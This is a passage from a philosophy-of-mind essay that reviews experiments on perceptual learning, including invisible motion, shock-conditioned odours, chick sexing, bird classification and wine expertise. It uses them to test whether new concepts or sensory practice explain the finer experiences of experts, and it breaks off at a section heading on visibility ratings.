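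Watanabe and colleagues took the result to mean that frequent exposure is enough to sensitise the visual system. A 2003 experiment by Seitz and Watanabe, cited by Nishina (2007), complicated this. People again improved on motion they could not see, but only on motion that coincided with the targets of their main task. Perhaps finding a target triggers a signal that, much as a reward would, strengthens whatever the visual system is registering at that moment, without the learner needing to know what that is.

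Wang, Tamaki and colleagues (2021), in *Visual perceptual learning of a primitive feature in human V1/V2*, removed the display from training as well. The display showed dots moving in a range of directions, which people see as flowing in the average direction. People in a scanner received feedback that improved when activity in V1 and V2, the next visual area, came closer to the pattern that this display normally evokes. They did not know the purpose of the experiment and said afterwards that they had neither seen nor imagined the motion. They still became more sensitive to the dots' individual directions, though not specifically to the overall flow.

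This is strong evidence that sensitivity to a feature can rise without concepts or awareness of that feature during learning. It is weaker evidence about how things look afterwards. Someone who detects upward motion more often may now see it more clearly, or may be making better use of the same blurry impression. Either way, people already knew what upward motion was, so they had no obvious need for a new concept.

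### Two smells that came apart

Watanabe's participants could already see the trained motion if enough dots took part, whereas Li, Howard and colleagues started with a difference that people could not detect at all. Their experiment, in *Aversive learning enhances perceptual and cortical discrimination of indiscriminable odor cues* (2008), used enantiomers, molecules that are mirror images of each other. Yong (2008), in *The smell of danger*, reports that 12 volunteers sniffed two grassy-smelling forms of 2-butanol. On each trial they tried to pick the odd one out of three bottles, two with one form and one with the other. They were right 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

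The researchers then gave the volunteers an electric shock whenever they smelled one of the two forms. Afterwards their scores more than doubled. The volunteers still could not distinguish a second pair of mirror-image molecules, which the researchers never paired with shocks, so general practice at smelling does not explain the gain. Brain scans showed that the two forms of 2-butanol at first produced similar patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, a region that helps people learn new smells. The patterns later became more distinct, although the overall level of activity stayed the same.

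Rosenthal's argument from wine depends on novices already being able to beat chance when made to guess. Li's volunteers could not do this before training, so there is no sign that they already had a finer sensation that a new concept could reveal. Their noses must have registered some difference, or the shocks could not have taught them anything, but they could not use it to choose a bottle. Under Rosenthal's own method of mapping sensations, the most likely description is that training gave them a new mental quality.

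The shocks might have given the volunteers a new concept, the smell that comes before a shock. This would not explain how they learned to tell the two odours apart, because they could not have applied the concept by smell until they could do that. It might have helped indirectly, since expecting pain gave them a good reason to sniff carefully, which they did not have with the control pair.

It is less clear whether the odours also came to smell different. Li and colleagues describe them as "initially smelling the same" and later becoming "perceptually distinct", but a person could choose the correct bottle without consciously smelling a difference. The anthropologist Greg Downey wrote in Neuroanthropology's *Smell, fear and sensory learning* (2008) that the volunteers certainly knew about the shocks but might not have been able to tell the scents apart consciously.

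Gibson's definition of perceptual learning also requires the change to last, and it may not. Li (2014) acknowledged in *Learning to smell danger* that there was virtually no human evidence of lasting change in the olfactory cortex after such training. She also noted that each small volume in a brain scan contains millions of neurons, so the scans show only large-scale patterns.

Unpleasant experiences do not always sharpen perception. *Examining the impact of cue similarity and fear learning on perceptual tuning* reports two preregistered online experiments, with 245 and 121 people, that paired a striped pattern at a particular tilt with unpleasant pictures. People learned the connection but became no better at telling tilts apart, even when a very similar tilt signalled safety. *Auditory aversive learning increases discrimination thresholds* (2011) reports that people who had heard a tone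 together with something unpleasant needed larger differences to tell tones apart. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a sound very like a dangerous one probably calls for the same response, so it is safer not to hear them as different. These findings do not contradict Li's result for smell, but Li's study had only 12 volunteers, so it is a weak basis for general claims about emotion and perception.

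In *Sweet reward increases implicit discrimination of similar odors*, researchers paired one of two similar odours with chocolate. People still showed no sign of telling the odours apart in the three-bottle test, and they rated both as about equally pleasant, but they inhaled the rewarded odour more strongly. Whether discrimination has improved can therefore depend on which response an experimenter measures.

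### Flies, rats and infants

Fruit flies, which few people would credit with concepts of the odours they smell, can learn something like what Li's volunteers learned. An abstract in *Sample records for odor discrimination learning* compares training in which flies smelled a single odour with reinforcement to training in which they also smelled a similar odour without reinforcement. The second kind made them less likely to treat the two odours alike.

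The type of training matters for rats too. In *Generalized vs. stimulus-specific learned fear differentially modifies stimulus encoding*, Chen, Barnes and Wilson (2011) recorded from single cells in the piriform cortex and found that fear of one odour altered the cells' responses differently from a fear that spread to similar odours. Training also changes hearing. According to *Imprinting modulates processing of visual information in the visual wulst of chicks*, owl monkeys that practised telling tones apart developed a larger cortical area for the trained frequency.

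Animals might have simple concepts, and Berger and Rosenthal do not hold that concepts require language. But if new concepts explained all sharpening, the fly would need a new concept for each odour it learned to tell apart. It is simpler to say that reinforcement adjusted the fly's responses to smells.

Improvement in infants is harder to interpret because they would get better at many things without any particular experience. Kellman and Garrigan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that infants' basic abilities to perceive objects, faces, motion and depth come mainly from innate or early-maturing mechanisms. An experiment on learning therefore has to vary what infants experience. In 2002, Jessica Maye, Janet Werker and LouAnn Gerken did this by playing babies of six and eight months a little over two minutes of syllables ranging from one like "da" to one like "ta".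 Some babies heard mostly syllables near the two ends of the range, and others heard mostly those in the middle. Afterwards, only the first group showed that they could tell the two end syllables apart.

The babies received no labels or feedback, so the difference between the groups came only from the distribution of sounds they heard. But this comparison does not show whether the first group's hearing became sharper or the second group's became duller.

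Labels did matter in a 2009 study by Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson. Parents showed their babies picture books of monkey faces for three months, starting when the babies were six months old. Infants normally lose much of their ability to tell individual monkeys apart by nine months. Babies kept this ability if their books gave each monkey its own name, but not if the books called every face "monkey" or gave no names. A higher-order theorist might take this as support, but the individual names may simply have encouraged babies to look for what distinguished one face from the next.

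### Recordings from trained animals

Perceptual learning could change the sensory signals, the readout of those signals, or both. A better readout need not alter the sensory state. Researchers can look for the change by recording from single cells in trained animals.

In 2001, Schoups and colleagues reported that training monkeys to identify the tilt of a grating, a pattern of stripes, at one location changed some cells in V1. These cells, which preferred a tilt slightly to one side of the trained one, became more sensitive to small changes around the trained tilt. This makes sense because a cell distinguishes two tilts best where its response rises or falls steeply, and its response is nearly flat around its preferred tilt.

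Suppose a cell fires 20 times on average for a grating at 45 degrees and 21 times for one at 46 degrees, with a standard deviation of 4. Its d′ for the two tilts is 0.25. If training steepens the cell's tuning curve so that the averages become 20 and 22, d′ doubles to 0.5. An observer who could average 16 such cells, each varying independently, would have a d′ √16, or 4, times as large, so training would raise it from 1.0 to 2.0, as much as the taster gained from her course in the earlier example.

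Ghose, Yang and Maunsell published a much less encouraging result in 2002. They trained monkeys for more than six months to discriminate tilts. The animals became far better than untrained monkeys, but only around the trained tilt. In V1 and V2, the cells serving the trained location hardly differed from those serving an untrained one. The clearest difference was that slightly fewer cells preferred the trained tilt, which would be surprising if the animals had improved by devoting more of V1 to it.

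Pooling signals from more V1 cells does not enlarge the proportional gain from training. If training raises each cell's d′ by 10%, the pooled d′ also rises by 10%, whether the pool has 16 cells or 1,600. A monkey whose d′ improves by much more than that must also combine the signals better or draw on changes elsewhere.

In 2008, Law and Gold looked at a later stage of visual processing. They trained monkeys to judge the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving and to answer with an eye movement. As the monkeys improved, the responses of motion-sensitive cells in the middle temporal area (MT) did not change. Responses did change in the lateral intraparietal area, where cells respond as an animal accumulates evidence and prepares to move its eyes. The monkeys seem to have learned to interpret motion signals that had not themselves improved, as the reweighting model would predict.

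The three experiments used different tasks, and no simple pattern reconciles all the results. *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex* notes that many researchers found little or no change in the V1 of primates but did find changes in later visual areas. Zohary and colleagues, for example, found that training on motion made cells in MT, one of these later areas, more sensitive. The paper's own recordings were from cats, whose V1 cells shifted clearly towards finer stripes after training. The difference in species may explain some of the disagreement, but not why MT changed in the monkeys in one experiment and not in those in another.

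### What scans of people add

After practice, people's brains respond differently at an early stage of vision. The recent review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* cites changes in the C1, the first part of the visual cortex's electrical response to a sight. It also cites experiments in which people practised detecting motion and the electrical response changed about a tenth of a second after the stimulus appeared. The C1 changes are better evidence of an early effect, because a tenth of a second gives later areas time to send signals back to V1.

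Such feedback could account for some changes in V1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2002 experiment by Schwartz, Maquet and Frith in which learning changed activity in V1, apparently through the influence of higher areas. The philosopher Ariel Cecchi argues that cognition altered perception in this case. If she is right, learning that changes V1 may still depend on thought, though influence from a higher area need not involve a new concept.

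Other scans suggest that perceptual learning involves areas beyond V1. Shibata, Chang and colleagues (2012), in *Decoding Reveals Plasticity in V3A as a Result of Motion Perceptual Learning*, trained people to detect motion and then compared their improvement in each direction with activity patterns in eight visual areas. Only the patterns in V3A, an area that responds strongly to motion, closely matched the improvement. *Tactile-to-Visual Cross-Modal Transfer of Texture Categorisation Following Training* mentions scans in which training on tilt reduced activity for trained and untrained orientations alike, whereas other researchers have found increases only for the trained stimulus. Differences in tasks and stimuli may explain the inconsistency.

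Researchers still use behavioural results to argue that perceptual learning takes place in V1. *Perceptual learning improves spatial contrast sensitivity in older adults* reports a recent experiment in which training improved older people's ability to see the finest stripes they could detect. The paper attributes this to V1 because V1 cells prefer finer stripes than cells in the next visual area. But the same improvement could occur if the brain learned to give more weight to the V1 cells that already responded to fine stripes. The argument identifies which signals the improvement relied on, but gives little evidence of whether those signals changed.

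### Training two places at once

Researchers first looked in V1 mainly because learning seemed confined to the trained location. Xiao and colleagues challenged that finding in 2008 with a method they called double training. People who practised judging the contrast of a pattern at one location gained little at a second location, as usual. Other people did the same contrast practice but also practised judging tilt, and only tilt, at the second location. Their improvement in judging contrast then transferred completely to the second location.

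As an invented example, suppose the smallest difference in contrast that someone can detect falls from 20% to 12% at the trained location, but only from 20% to 18% at the other location. A quarter of the gain has then transferred. After tilt practice at the other location, the smallest detectable difference there also falls to 12%, so all of the gain has transferred.

If people had improved because the V1 cells for the first location changed, practising tilt judgements at a second location should not have spread the improvement there, since the cells for that location had never been used for a contrast judgement. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed that much of the learning takes place in higher brain areas that are not tied to one location, and that some practice at a new location allows the learning to apply there. A reweighting model is also consistent with this result if it includes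 channels that respond to a pattern wherever it appears.

Even the learning in Karni and Sagi's texture task may be less specific than it first seemed. In 2012, Harris, Gliksberg and Sagi reported that it transferred to a new location when they inserted extra displays that prevented the visual system from adapting to the repeated texture. Specificity might therefore result partly from showing people the same thing thousands of times. Adaptation does not explain why the original learning was mostly limited to one eye, though. Double training does not always make learning transfer, either, since Liang and colleagues found in 2015 that learning to discriminate directions of motion remained specific after it.

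These experiments weaken the argument that a new skill cannot be conceptual if it works in only one place. In a 2016 paper, "Perceptual Learning at a Conceptual Level", Rui Wang, Cong Yu and colleagues reported that people who practised judging the tilt of gratings improved just as much at judging the tilt of symmetrical dot patterns, which the brain processes at a later stage. They inferred that the learning was conceptual, and that people had learned something about tilt in general rather than about gratings.

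This is a concept only in a thin sense. Wang's participants could already think about tilts, compare them and describe the differences. They acquired a more precise way of judging tilt that worked across different patterns. Nothing suggests that they could use it in reasoning without a pattern in front of them, as the taster can use her concept of tannin when she chooses a young Barolo from a list. A higher-order theorist could still claim that practice refined their existing concept of tilt, and that the finer concept then made them aware of finer differences. That would fit Wang's result but not the learning from invisible motion, at least while the learning was going on, and it is hard to apply to fruit flies.

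### What the learner sees

Researchers no longer have good reason to look for a single site of perceptual learning. The evidence that learning changes V1 is strongest for simple features, such as fine stripes, and weakest for decisions about moving dots. Transfer between locations suggests that people usually learn something general as well as anything specific to the trained location. Where the change occurs affects how much each experiment can support the first-order account of expertise.

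Changes in V1 or the piriform cortex support the view that perception itself changes, because they are changes in how the brain registers the stimulus. If only judgement changed, it is hard to explain why the brain's responses to Li's two odours became more distinct. This might have happened because one odour now signalled danger, but then the same should have happened in the amygdala, a region central to learned fear. Yong reports that the amygdala never came to distinguish the two odours as well as the piriform cortex did.

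Law and Gold's monkeys are a much better case for the judgement-only view. If cells in MT responded to the dots as they had before training, the monkeys may have seen what they always saw and become better at choosing where to look. On Tye's theory, a better readout of MT might still change what they saw, but they showed their improvement only in a single trained response, and it is unclear whether the motion became available to their beliefs. Block's appeal to the biology of perception leads more naturally to the conclusion that their experience stayed the same.

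Human learners could at least say whether the dots had started to look different, but a monkey can report only the direction it chose.

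## Do new concepts do work of their own?

Practice can sharpen perception in learners who gain no new concept, but gaining one may still help. To test this, an experimenter would give two groups the same sights or tastes and teach the concept to only one. Researchers have come fairly close to this with photographs of chicks and owls. In studies of wine, they have mostly compared experts with novices, who differ in both tasting experience and knowledge.

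### A minute of instruction

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching, but combs and other obvious signs of sex appear only after about a month. A professional sexer therefore presses open the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bead for about half a second. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The psychologist Irving Biederman tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference in published pictures of these beads, but failed. Then he watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. In males the bead bulges outwards, and in females it is flat or concave.

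Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill people could gain from this one fact. They showed 18 of the pictures, half of each sex, to 36 students and staff who knew nothing about chick sexing, and asked them to go by intuition. The novices were right 60.5% of the time. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and how to tell a male's, which looks round, from a female's, which looks pointed or flat. They judged the pictures again in a new order and were right 84% of the time. Another 16 people judged the pictures twice without seeing the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, who had done the job for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

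A minute's reading does not make a better chick sexer than 24 years of work. The pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and they were still photographs, whereas a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. One photograph made a female's bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. The instructed and uninstructed groups also came from different universities, which weakens the design.

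Even so, the effect of the sheet was large, and both groups had seen the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did. The picture-by-picture correlation between the novices' and professionals' accuracy rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it.

If the novices misjudged males and females equally often, their d′ rose from about 0.5 to about 2.0 in a minute, a bigger gain than the taster in the earlier example made in a whole course. Sensory signals are unlikely to change that fast. The novices could already see the difference between a bulge and a hollow, and the sheet showed them where to look for that difference. A large rise in d′ is therefore compatible with no change in early perception.

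The experiment is strong evidence that knowledge can have effects that exposure does not. But the novices already had the concepts of roundness and flatness, and they acquired a belief linking those concepts to a spot in the picture and to the sex of the chick. Rosenthal's argument from wine concerns concepts that a person applies to her own sensations, and the novices learned none of these. Biederman and Shiffrar also did not ask whether the pictures looked different afterwards. The pictures may have looked different, since a bead that was lost among the folds could now stand out, but Connolly would explain that by attention.

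None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked their answers. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers say they often have no idea how they decide. The sexers Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed could say more. They looked for the bead, but they also matched each chick to one of many "types", which one sexer put at 45 for each sex. On average they thought they had needed 3.3 years to reach their best, and they had spent much of that time learning the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the rule about shape handles the common chicks, while the rare ones require memories of particular cases. If so, instruction can save a learner months of searching for the right cue, but she still has to see the unusual chicks. An album of labelled pictures might show them to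 her sooner.

### Sorting birds by species or by family

Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, trained people for most of a week to sort birds at different levels of detail. Some people specialised in owls and others in wading birds. Each person learned to identify ten species in their own family, but only to name the other family as a whole. An owl specialist, for instance, learned to tell an eastern screech owl from a burrowing owl, but answered only "wading bird" for the other family. Everyone saw both families on the same number of trials, with feedback on wrong answers. The researchers dropped seven of their 28 participants for failing to learn the first six species on the first day.

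Before and after training, people saw two photographs for 150 milliseconds each and judged whether the birds belonged to the same species. For the photographs used in training, d′ rose from 1.87 to 4.13 in the family that people had sorted by species. In the other family, where people had seen the birds but called them all "owl", it rose from 1.66 to 2.21, about a quarter as much.

As with Goldstone's squares, people could have silently compared the names they had learned. This could also explain why species training helped with new photographs of the same species. Species that nobody had learned are a better test, because people had no names for them. On new wading birds, such as whooping cranes and snowy egrets, people trained on wading-bird species outperformed those who had learned only the family name. On new owls, such as the snowy owl and the spotted owl, the two kinds of training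 gave much the same result.

So the benefit was largest where learners had names to rely on. It shrank when they had none, and clearly remained only for wading birds. That remaining benefit is hard to explain by labels. People who learned to distinguish herons and egrets seem to have learned which features vary among wading birds, and could use those features on birds they had never classified.

Tanaka and colleagues reasonably conclude that categorising, and not just exposure, matters for expertise, but their two conditions differed in more than concepts. To name a species, a learner had to look for whatever set it apart, and was corrected if she picked the wrong feature, whereas she could say "owl" after a glance at the outline. Viewing time may also have differed, even though the number of trials was equal. In the naming task, each picture stayed on the screen until the learner pressed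 a key, for up to five seconds, and people take longer to identify species. In a related task on the second day, learners took an average of 1.39 seconds to check a species label and 0.94 seconds to check a family label.

An experiment could separate the concept from the practice by having one group name birds while another judges, equally often, whether two birds match, with feedback but no names. If both groups then did equally well on new species, the names would have added nothing. Some category learning clearly needs no names. Jenkin mentions experiments in which pigeons and mice learned to tell Renoirs from Picassos.

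In a follow-up, *A reevaluation of the electrophysiological correlates of expert object processing*, Scott, Tanaka and colleagues (2006) again trained people on owls and wading birds and found a starker contrast. After six days, only species-level training had improved their performance.

Experienced birdwatchers also think in finer categories. Tanaka and Philibert's *The Expertise of Perception* describes a 1991 study by Tanaka and Taylor of bird and dog experts with at least ten years' experience. Most people can list many features of birds or dogs in general but few that distinguish one species or breed. The experts listed as many distinctive features for species or breeds in their own field as for the general category, and many of these were visible details, such as a robin's eye-ring. In the other group's field they answered like novices, so general intelligence or eagerness to please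 does not explain their long lists. But people make such lists from memory, so a birdwatcher could know that robins have eye-rings and still see a robin the same way a novice looking at its eye would.

### What wine experts can smell

Wine experts have both the exposure and the concepts, so researchers must infer from the pattern of their skills which is responsible. If training mainly sharpens the senses, experts should detect fainter smells and tell similar ones apart. If it mainly adds knowledge, they should excel at classifying and describing.

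Wine experts are not more sensitive to smells in general. Several studies reported by Spence and Wang found that experts and non-experts could detect equally faint traces of 1-butanol, an alcohol used in standard smell tests that has no special connection with wine. In one of these studies, Bende and Nordin (1997) also asked people to detect a lemon smell mixed into a clove smell, and the professional tasters needed much less lemon than the controls did. Participants only had to choose between two samples, not describe them, so a richer vocabulary would not obviously help. Finding one thing in a mixture is also what tasters do at work. The result favours a change in perception or attention over a change in knowledge.

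The experts in Tempere's study could detect two compounds at lower concentrations than other people could, and tasters often meet both in wine. One was diacetyl, a buttery-smelling by-product of a fermentation used for some white wines. The other was a mixture of ethylphenols, which a spoilage yeast produces and which is considered a fault at high concentrations. Wine courses teach students to detect and describe aromas like diacetyl. A higher-order theorist might point out that the experts became sensitive to smells for which they had learned a concept. But the same courses also have students sniff the smells, and experts were no more sensitive than others to cork taint, another fault. Spence and Wang suggest that sensitivity to cork taint depends more on genes than on training.

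The evidence on how well experts tell wines apart is limited. In 1966 Walk gave four experts and four novices three glasses at a time, two of them identical, and asked for the odd one out. Only the experts beat chance over eight trials. More recently, Wang and colleagues tested 19 members of Oxford University's blind-tasting team and 13 controls on a similar task with odours, before and after five weeks of wine training. The tasters' average score rose by 0.63 and the controls' fell by 1.25. The difference was statistically significant, but about two thirds of it came from the controls getting worse, and the results were preliminary.

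Experts and novices differ more when they classify wines. In a 1997 study by Solomon, experts sorted wines by grape variety, a category that a person has to learn about, while non-experts went by sensation, sorting them by how sweet or fruity they were. Expertise made no difference when Ballester and colleagues had people sort 18 wines as white, red or rosé by smell alone, from dark glasses. Both groups could identify the reds and whites but not the rosés. If years of tasting had made experts' sense of smell much sharper, one might expect them to have done better.

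Brain scans also weakly support the role of knowledge. In 2005 Castriota-Scanderbeg and colleagues compared seven sommeliers with seven other men while they tasted wine. The sommeliers had more activity in a frontal region that supports working memory, while the others had more in the primary taste cortex and the amygdala. This fits the idea that experts analyse what they drink, which they could do whether or not it tastes different to them. But the men lay flat while a tube delivered two millilitres of wine at a time, so they could not look at, swirl or sniff it.

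### Remembering wines without words

The effect of concepts should be easier to find in memory, because a name ought to help somebody remember a smell. Annett and colleagues found in the 1990s that people later recognised fewer odours if they had done a verbal task while smelling them than if they had done a visual one. Wine experts are good at both remembering and naming wine odours, so perhaps they remember the names rather than the smells.

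Knowledge helps wine experts remember words. Hughson and Boakes (2002) found that experts recalled lists of wine terms better when the terms were grouped into descriptions that could fit an actual wine. The experts apparently stored each description as one chunk, which requires knowing which terms belong together. Formally trained tasting panellists were also better at matching wines to written descriptions than people with long experience of wine but no formal training, which suggests that this skill depends on teaching as well as exposure. These results don't show that the experts had a more detailed experience of the wine.

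Memory for the smells themselves looks different. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts*, Croijmans and Majid (2016) tested how well 24 experts and 24 novices remembered the smells of wines, wine-related odours and common odours. Half the participants also named each smell. The experts remembered the wines better than the novices did, but had no advantage with the other odours. They were also better at naming odours, but this did not account for their better memory.

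*Wine experts' recognition of wine odors is not verbally mediated*, by Croijmans and colleagues, reports a later experiment. According to PsyPost's *Wine experts' improved odor memory is independent of their ability to name* (2021), its 146 participants, 66 of them experts, each had to memorise ten wine odours and ten common ones. Some had to keep a series of digits in mind at the same time, which makes it hard to name a smell silently. The experts again recognised the wine odours better than the novices did, and the researchers found no sign that the digits disrupted their memory.

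These results count against the idea that wine experts remember wines by remembering words. They fit better with imprinting, or with some other lasting effect of having smelled many wines. In earlier studies, Parr and colleagues had similarly attributed experts' better odour memory more to perceptual memory than to knowledge of meanings. But failing to find a disruption is weaker evidence than showing that there was none. And a concept need not be a word. An expert who is busy remembering digits might still recognise a smell as a Riesling's, without saying so to herself, and remember it that way. Berger and Rosenthal do not tie concepts to language, so they can accept that names play no part here and still hold that concepts do.

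Describing an experience can even make it harder to recognize. Melcher and Schooler had people taste a red wine, and asked some of them to describe it before picking it out from among several others. Describing the wine made recognition worse for regular drinkers who had no training, but not for trained experts or people who didn't drink wine. The untrained drinkers seem to have been better at tasting wine than at describing it, so their own poor descriptions misled them. If so, they had been using details of the taste that they could not put into words, and experts avoided the problem because they could describe what they tasted.

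### People who choose to become experts

Most of these studies compare existing experts with non-experts. The experts chose their profession, and perhaps people with unusual palates are more likely to take up wine. Hayes and Pickering found in 2011 that the genetic ability to taste a bitter substance called PROP is more common among wine experts than in the general population. Studies also define expertise in very different ways. Spence and Wang mention one that classified 331 people as experts or consumers based on a questionnaire, while others tested only winemakers, researchers and other professionals.

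The results partly address this problem. If experts had been born with better noses, they should be better with all smells, but their memory advantage was confined to wine. Innate talent could still explain why some people can learn about wine at all.

Studies that follow students through a course give more direct evidence. *Expertise Shapes Multimodal Imagery for Wine* (Croijmans, Speed and colleagues, 2020) did this for the ability to imagine a wine. It first compared 66 experts with 66 novices of similar age and sex, who rated how vividly they could imagine wines in scenes such as a restaurant dinner, on a scale from 1 to 5. For the smell of wine, the experts averaged 3.84 and the novices 3.17. For everyday smells, such as that of a worn shirt, the two groups hardly differed. The researchers then recruited people starting a six-month course that involved tasting some 600 to 800 wines,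 and a control group of occasional drinkers. Before the course, the students were no better than the controls at imagining wine, but afterwards they reported more vivid images of it.

This makes it less likely that a vivid imagination for wine turns people into experts. But only 20 of the 32 students completed the second questionnaire, compared with 37 of the 45 controls, and those who dropped out may have gained least. People who have paid for half a year of training may also expect to imagine wine better and rate themselves accordingly. Like any wine course, this one also taught concepts alongside tasting. Comparing students with sensory panellists, who train on wine without learning about grapes or regions, would better separate the effects of the two, although panellists learn descriptive terms too.

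### Forming a concept of something unnoticed

If a new concept makes a taster aware of a quality she was missing, she must first acquire the concept. But a novice who has never noticed the grip of tannin has nothing in her experience to attach the word to. If she has noticed it, she was aware of it before she acquired the concept, so the concept cannot explain her awareness.

The philosopher Anna Giustina develops a version of this problem. Giustina, in *Introspection Without Judgment*, is concerned with introspection, the act of attending to one's own current experience. Someone who knows the taste of papaya can introspect that she is having a papaya taste. Suppose, though, that a person has never tasted anything, because of a disorder of the taste buds from which she has just recovered, and somebody feeds her papaya while she is blindfolded. She can't classify the experience as papaya,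 as fruit or even as a taste. Giustina thinks she can still attend to it. Her main argument concerns basic concepts of experience, which people do not build from other concepts in the way they build "excruciating pain" from "excruciating" and "pain":

1. Almost none of these basic concepts are innate, so people have to acquire them.
2. People acquire most of them by introspecting experiences of the relevant kind.
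3. If introspection always required such concepts, people could not acquire most of them in that way.
4. So introspection does not always require such concepts.

She defends the second step with the example of an aspiring sommelier. Drinking many different wines isn't enough to acquire concepts of their tastes. She remarks that if it were, she would be an expert herself. The sommelier has to attend to each taste and store information about it.

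Giustina applies the same reasoning to higher-order thought theory in a footnote. To acquire the concept of a certain experience, a person plausibly has to have that experience consciously. But on Rosenthal's theory, the experience is conscious only if she has a thought about it. If that thought requires the concept, she can never acquire it.

Part of this difficulty disappears if the thought can use coarser concepts. The novice's taste might be conscious only as rough, and he might arrive at "tannic" by comparing rough wines with one another. Rosenthal's theory allows for this, as the sequence from oboe to woodwind to mere sound shows. But the novice eventually has to become aware of something that "rough" did not capture, and the theory still has to explain how he does so before he has the finer concept.

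One could reply more boldly on Rosenthal's behalf that the novice never needed to be aware of the quality to acquire a concept of it. Rosenthal holds that mental qualities occur unconsciously and have effects. Suppose the novice guesses which of two glasses is tannic and the teacher tells him whether he was right. His taste states differ between the glasses, although the wines taste the same to him. With each correction, the quality that tannin produces becomes more likely to prompt the answer "tannic". Eventually he can apply the concept reliably, first to wines and later to his own sensations, and only then does the taste become conscious to him as tannic. The process starts with an unconscious state, so it isn't circular. This account also contradicts Giustina's second step, since by introspection she means attention to conscious states only.

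Some evidence fits this reply. People got better at seeing motion after training in which they could not detect it, and many chick sexers make accurate decisions without knowing how. But the reply weakens the argument from wine. By the time the novice forms the concept, practice has already taught him to tell the wines apart, and a first-order theorist can say that this earlier change made the taste different. The concept's only remaining role is to make the quality conscious, and the order of events gives no reason to think it does.

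Giustina's argument is weaker for wine than for emotions. She concedes that people might acquire concepts of perceptual experiences by attending to things in the world, even if they could not acquire the concept of elation or anger that way. A taster might attend to the wine's roughness, form a concept of it, and only later use that concept to think about her own taste experience. First-order theorists can readily accept this, but Rosenthal would again have to say either that coarser concepts make her perception of the roughness conscious before she has the new concept, or that she forms the new concept from unconscious perception.

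### What a teacher's description can do

Most wine students learn to notice tannin because a teacher tells them what to look for. In *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, Burnston argues that such descriptions can play only a limited role. Some philosophers think that an expert's beliefs shape what her perception comes to represent. Burnston replies that beliefs could explain this only if the learner held them before the learning and they specifically described the new perceptual content. But a description helps only if it directs her to something she can already perceive. The new content is by definition something she couldn't perceive before, so the description that helped her cannot have described it.

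Burnston accepts that beliefs help. Suppose a bird nests only on high mountains. Somebody who knows this and can climb may learn to recognise its chicks, and perhaps could never have done so otherwise. But her knowledge only helped her get to where she could see them. He thinks that descriptions of what to look for work in the same way. In Goldstone's experiments, some people had to sort colours by saturation when they couldn't yet perceive it separately from brightness. Telling them to attend to saturation would have been useless, but practice with feedback taught them to separate the two.

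The best evidence for his view comes from a 2000 study by Sowden, Davies and Roling, in which inexperienced people studied X-ray images after learning that abnormalities appear as dots. They became able to see fainter dots, but those who had practised on bright dots did not improve on dark ones, or vice versa. Both groups had the same belief about dots, so that belief cannot explain why their skills differed.

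Burnston also cites the chick-sexing experiment, saying that the instructed novices improved but did not fully reach the level of experts. In fact, they did better than the experts in the picture test. His claim would be true of the hatchery, where years of practice with odd-looking chicks still help. The instructions worked at once because everybody can see the difference between a bulge and a hollow, so the experiment otherwise supports him.

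Burnston's condition that beliefs must describe the new content is demanding. A teacher can describe a quality the student has not yet noticed by relating it to sensations he already knows, for example by saying that it dries the mouth, whereas acid makes the mouth water. The student can then use dryness and saliva to check his own guesses, and over several hundred glasses the description partly replaces a teacher's corrections. Burnston can still say that the description causes learning without becoming part of what the student learns to perceive, but it contributes more than getting someone up a mountain does.

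The argument isn't aimed at Rosenthal, who places the role of concepts in awareness rather than perception, but he faces a similar question. Consider a student who hears the description and suddenly notices the grip on his gums. If he couldn't already pick it out under some concept, such as "drying", the words would have meant nothing to him. If he could, the teacher has got him to use a concept he already had, and he didn't need a new one.

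### Knowledge in a chess player's eye

Chess is a harder case for Burnston, because the units that players learn to see depend on rules that can't be seen on the board. Jenkin thinks information can gradually pass from thought into perception when certain beliefs or inferences repeatedly accompany the same kind of sight. A player who keeps working out that a bishop protects a pawn may come to see the two as a unit. Jenkin leaves open whether such a unit is a rational response to what the player knows or is merely caused by it.

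Burnston's argument allows for this. The beginner can already see the bishop and the pawn and think about how they are related. She gains the ability to take them in at a glance. No rule of chess describes that ability, so Burnston would credit it to practice. On his account, the rules only determined which pieces she looked at together.

Exposure alone might produce some of the units. Players follow the rules, so certain arrangements recur in real games, and people pick up recurring combinations of shapes without any instruction. To find out how much knowing the rules contributes, an experimenter could show the same positions equally often to two groups of beginners, one that knows how the pieces move and one that has learned different moves. If the groups formed different units, knowledge would have guided their learning, because both had seen the same positions. Pevtzow and Goldstone's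 experiment with line drawings makes this outcome plausible.

That would be an effect of concepts on expert perception, but not the one Rosenthal describes. The players' thoughts about bishops and pawns would change how the board looks by changing the players' first-order states. None of those thoughts would need to be about the players' own experience.

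## Do better discrimination and greater awareness come together?

On Rosenthal's theory, concepts affect a person's awareness of her own states. An experiment that measures only how well people discriminate cannot detect that effect, so researchers have to measure awareness too and see whether discrimination and awareness change together.

On a simple first-order account, a taster's experience becomes finer whenever her perception does, whereas Rosenthal allows discrimination and awareness to change separately. If the two always changed together, that would not refute him, but there would be little left for higher-order thoughts to explain. A lasting gap between them would be a problem for the first-order theorist.

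### Ratings of visibility and confidence

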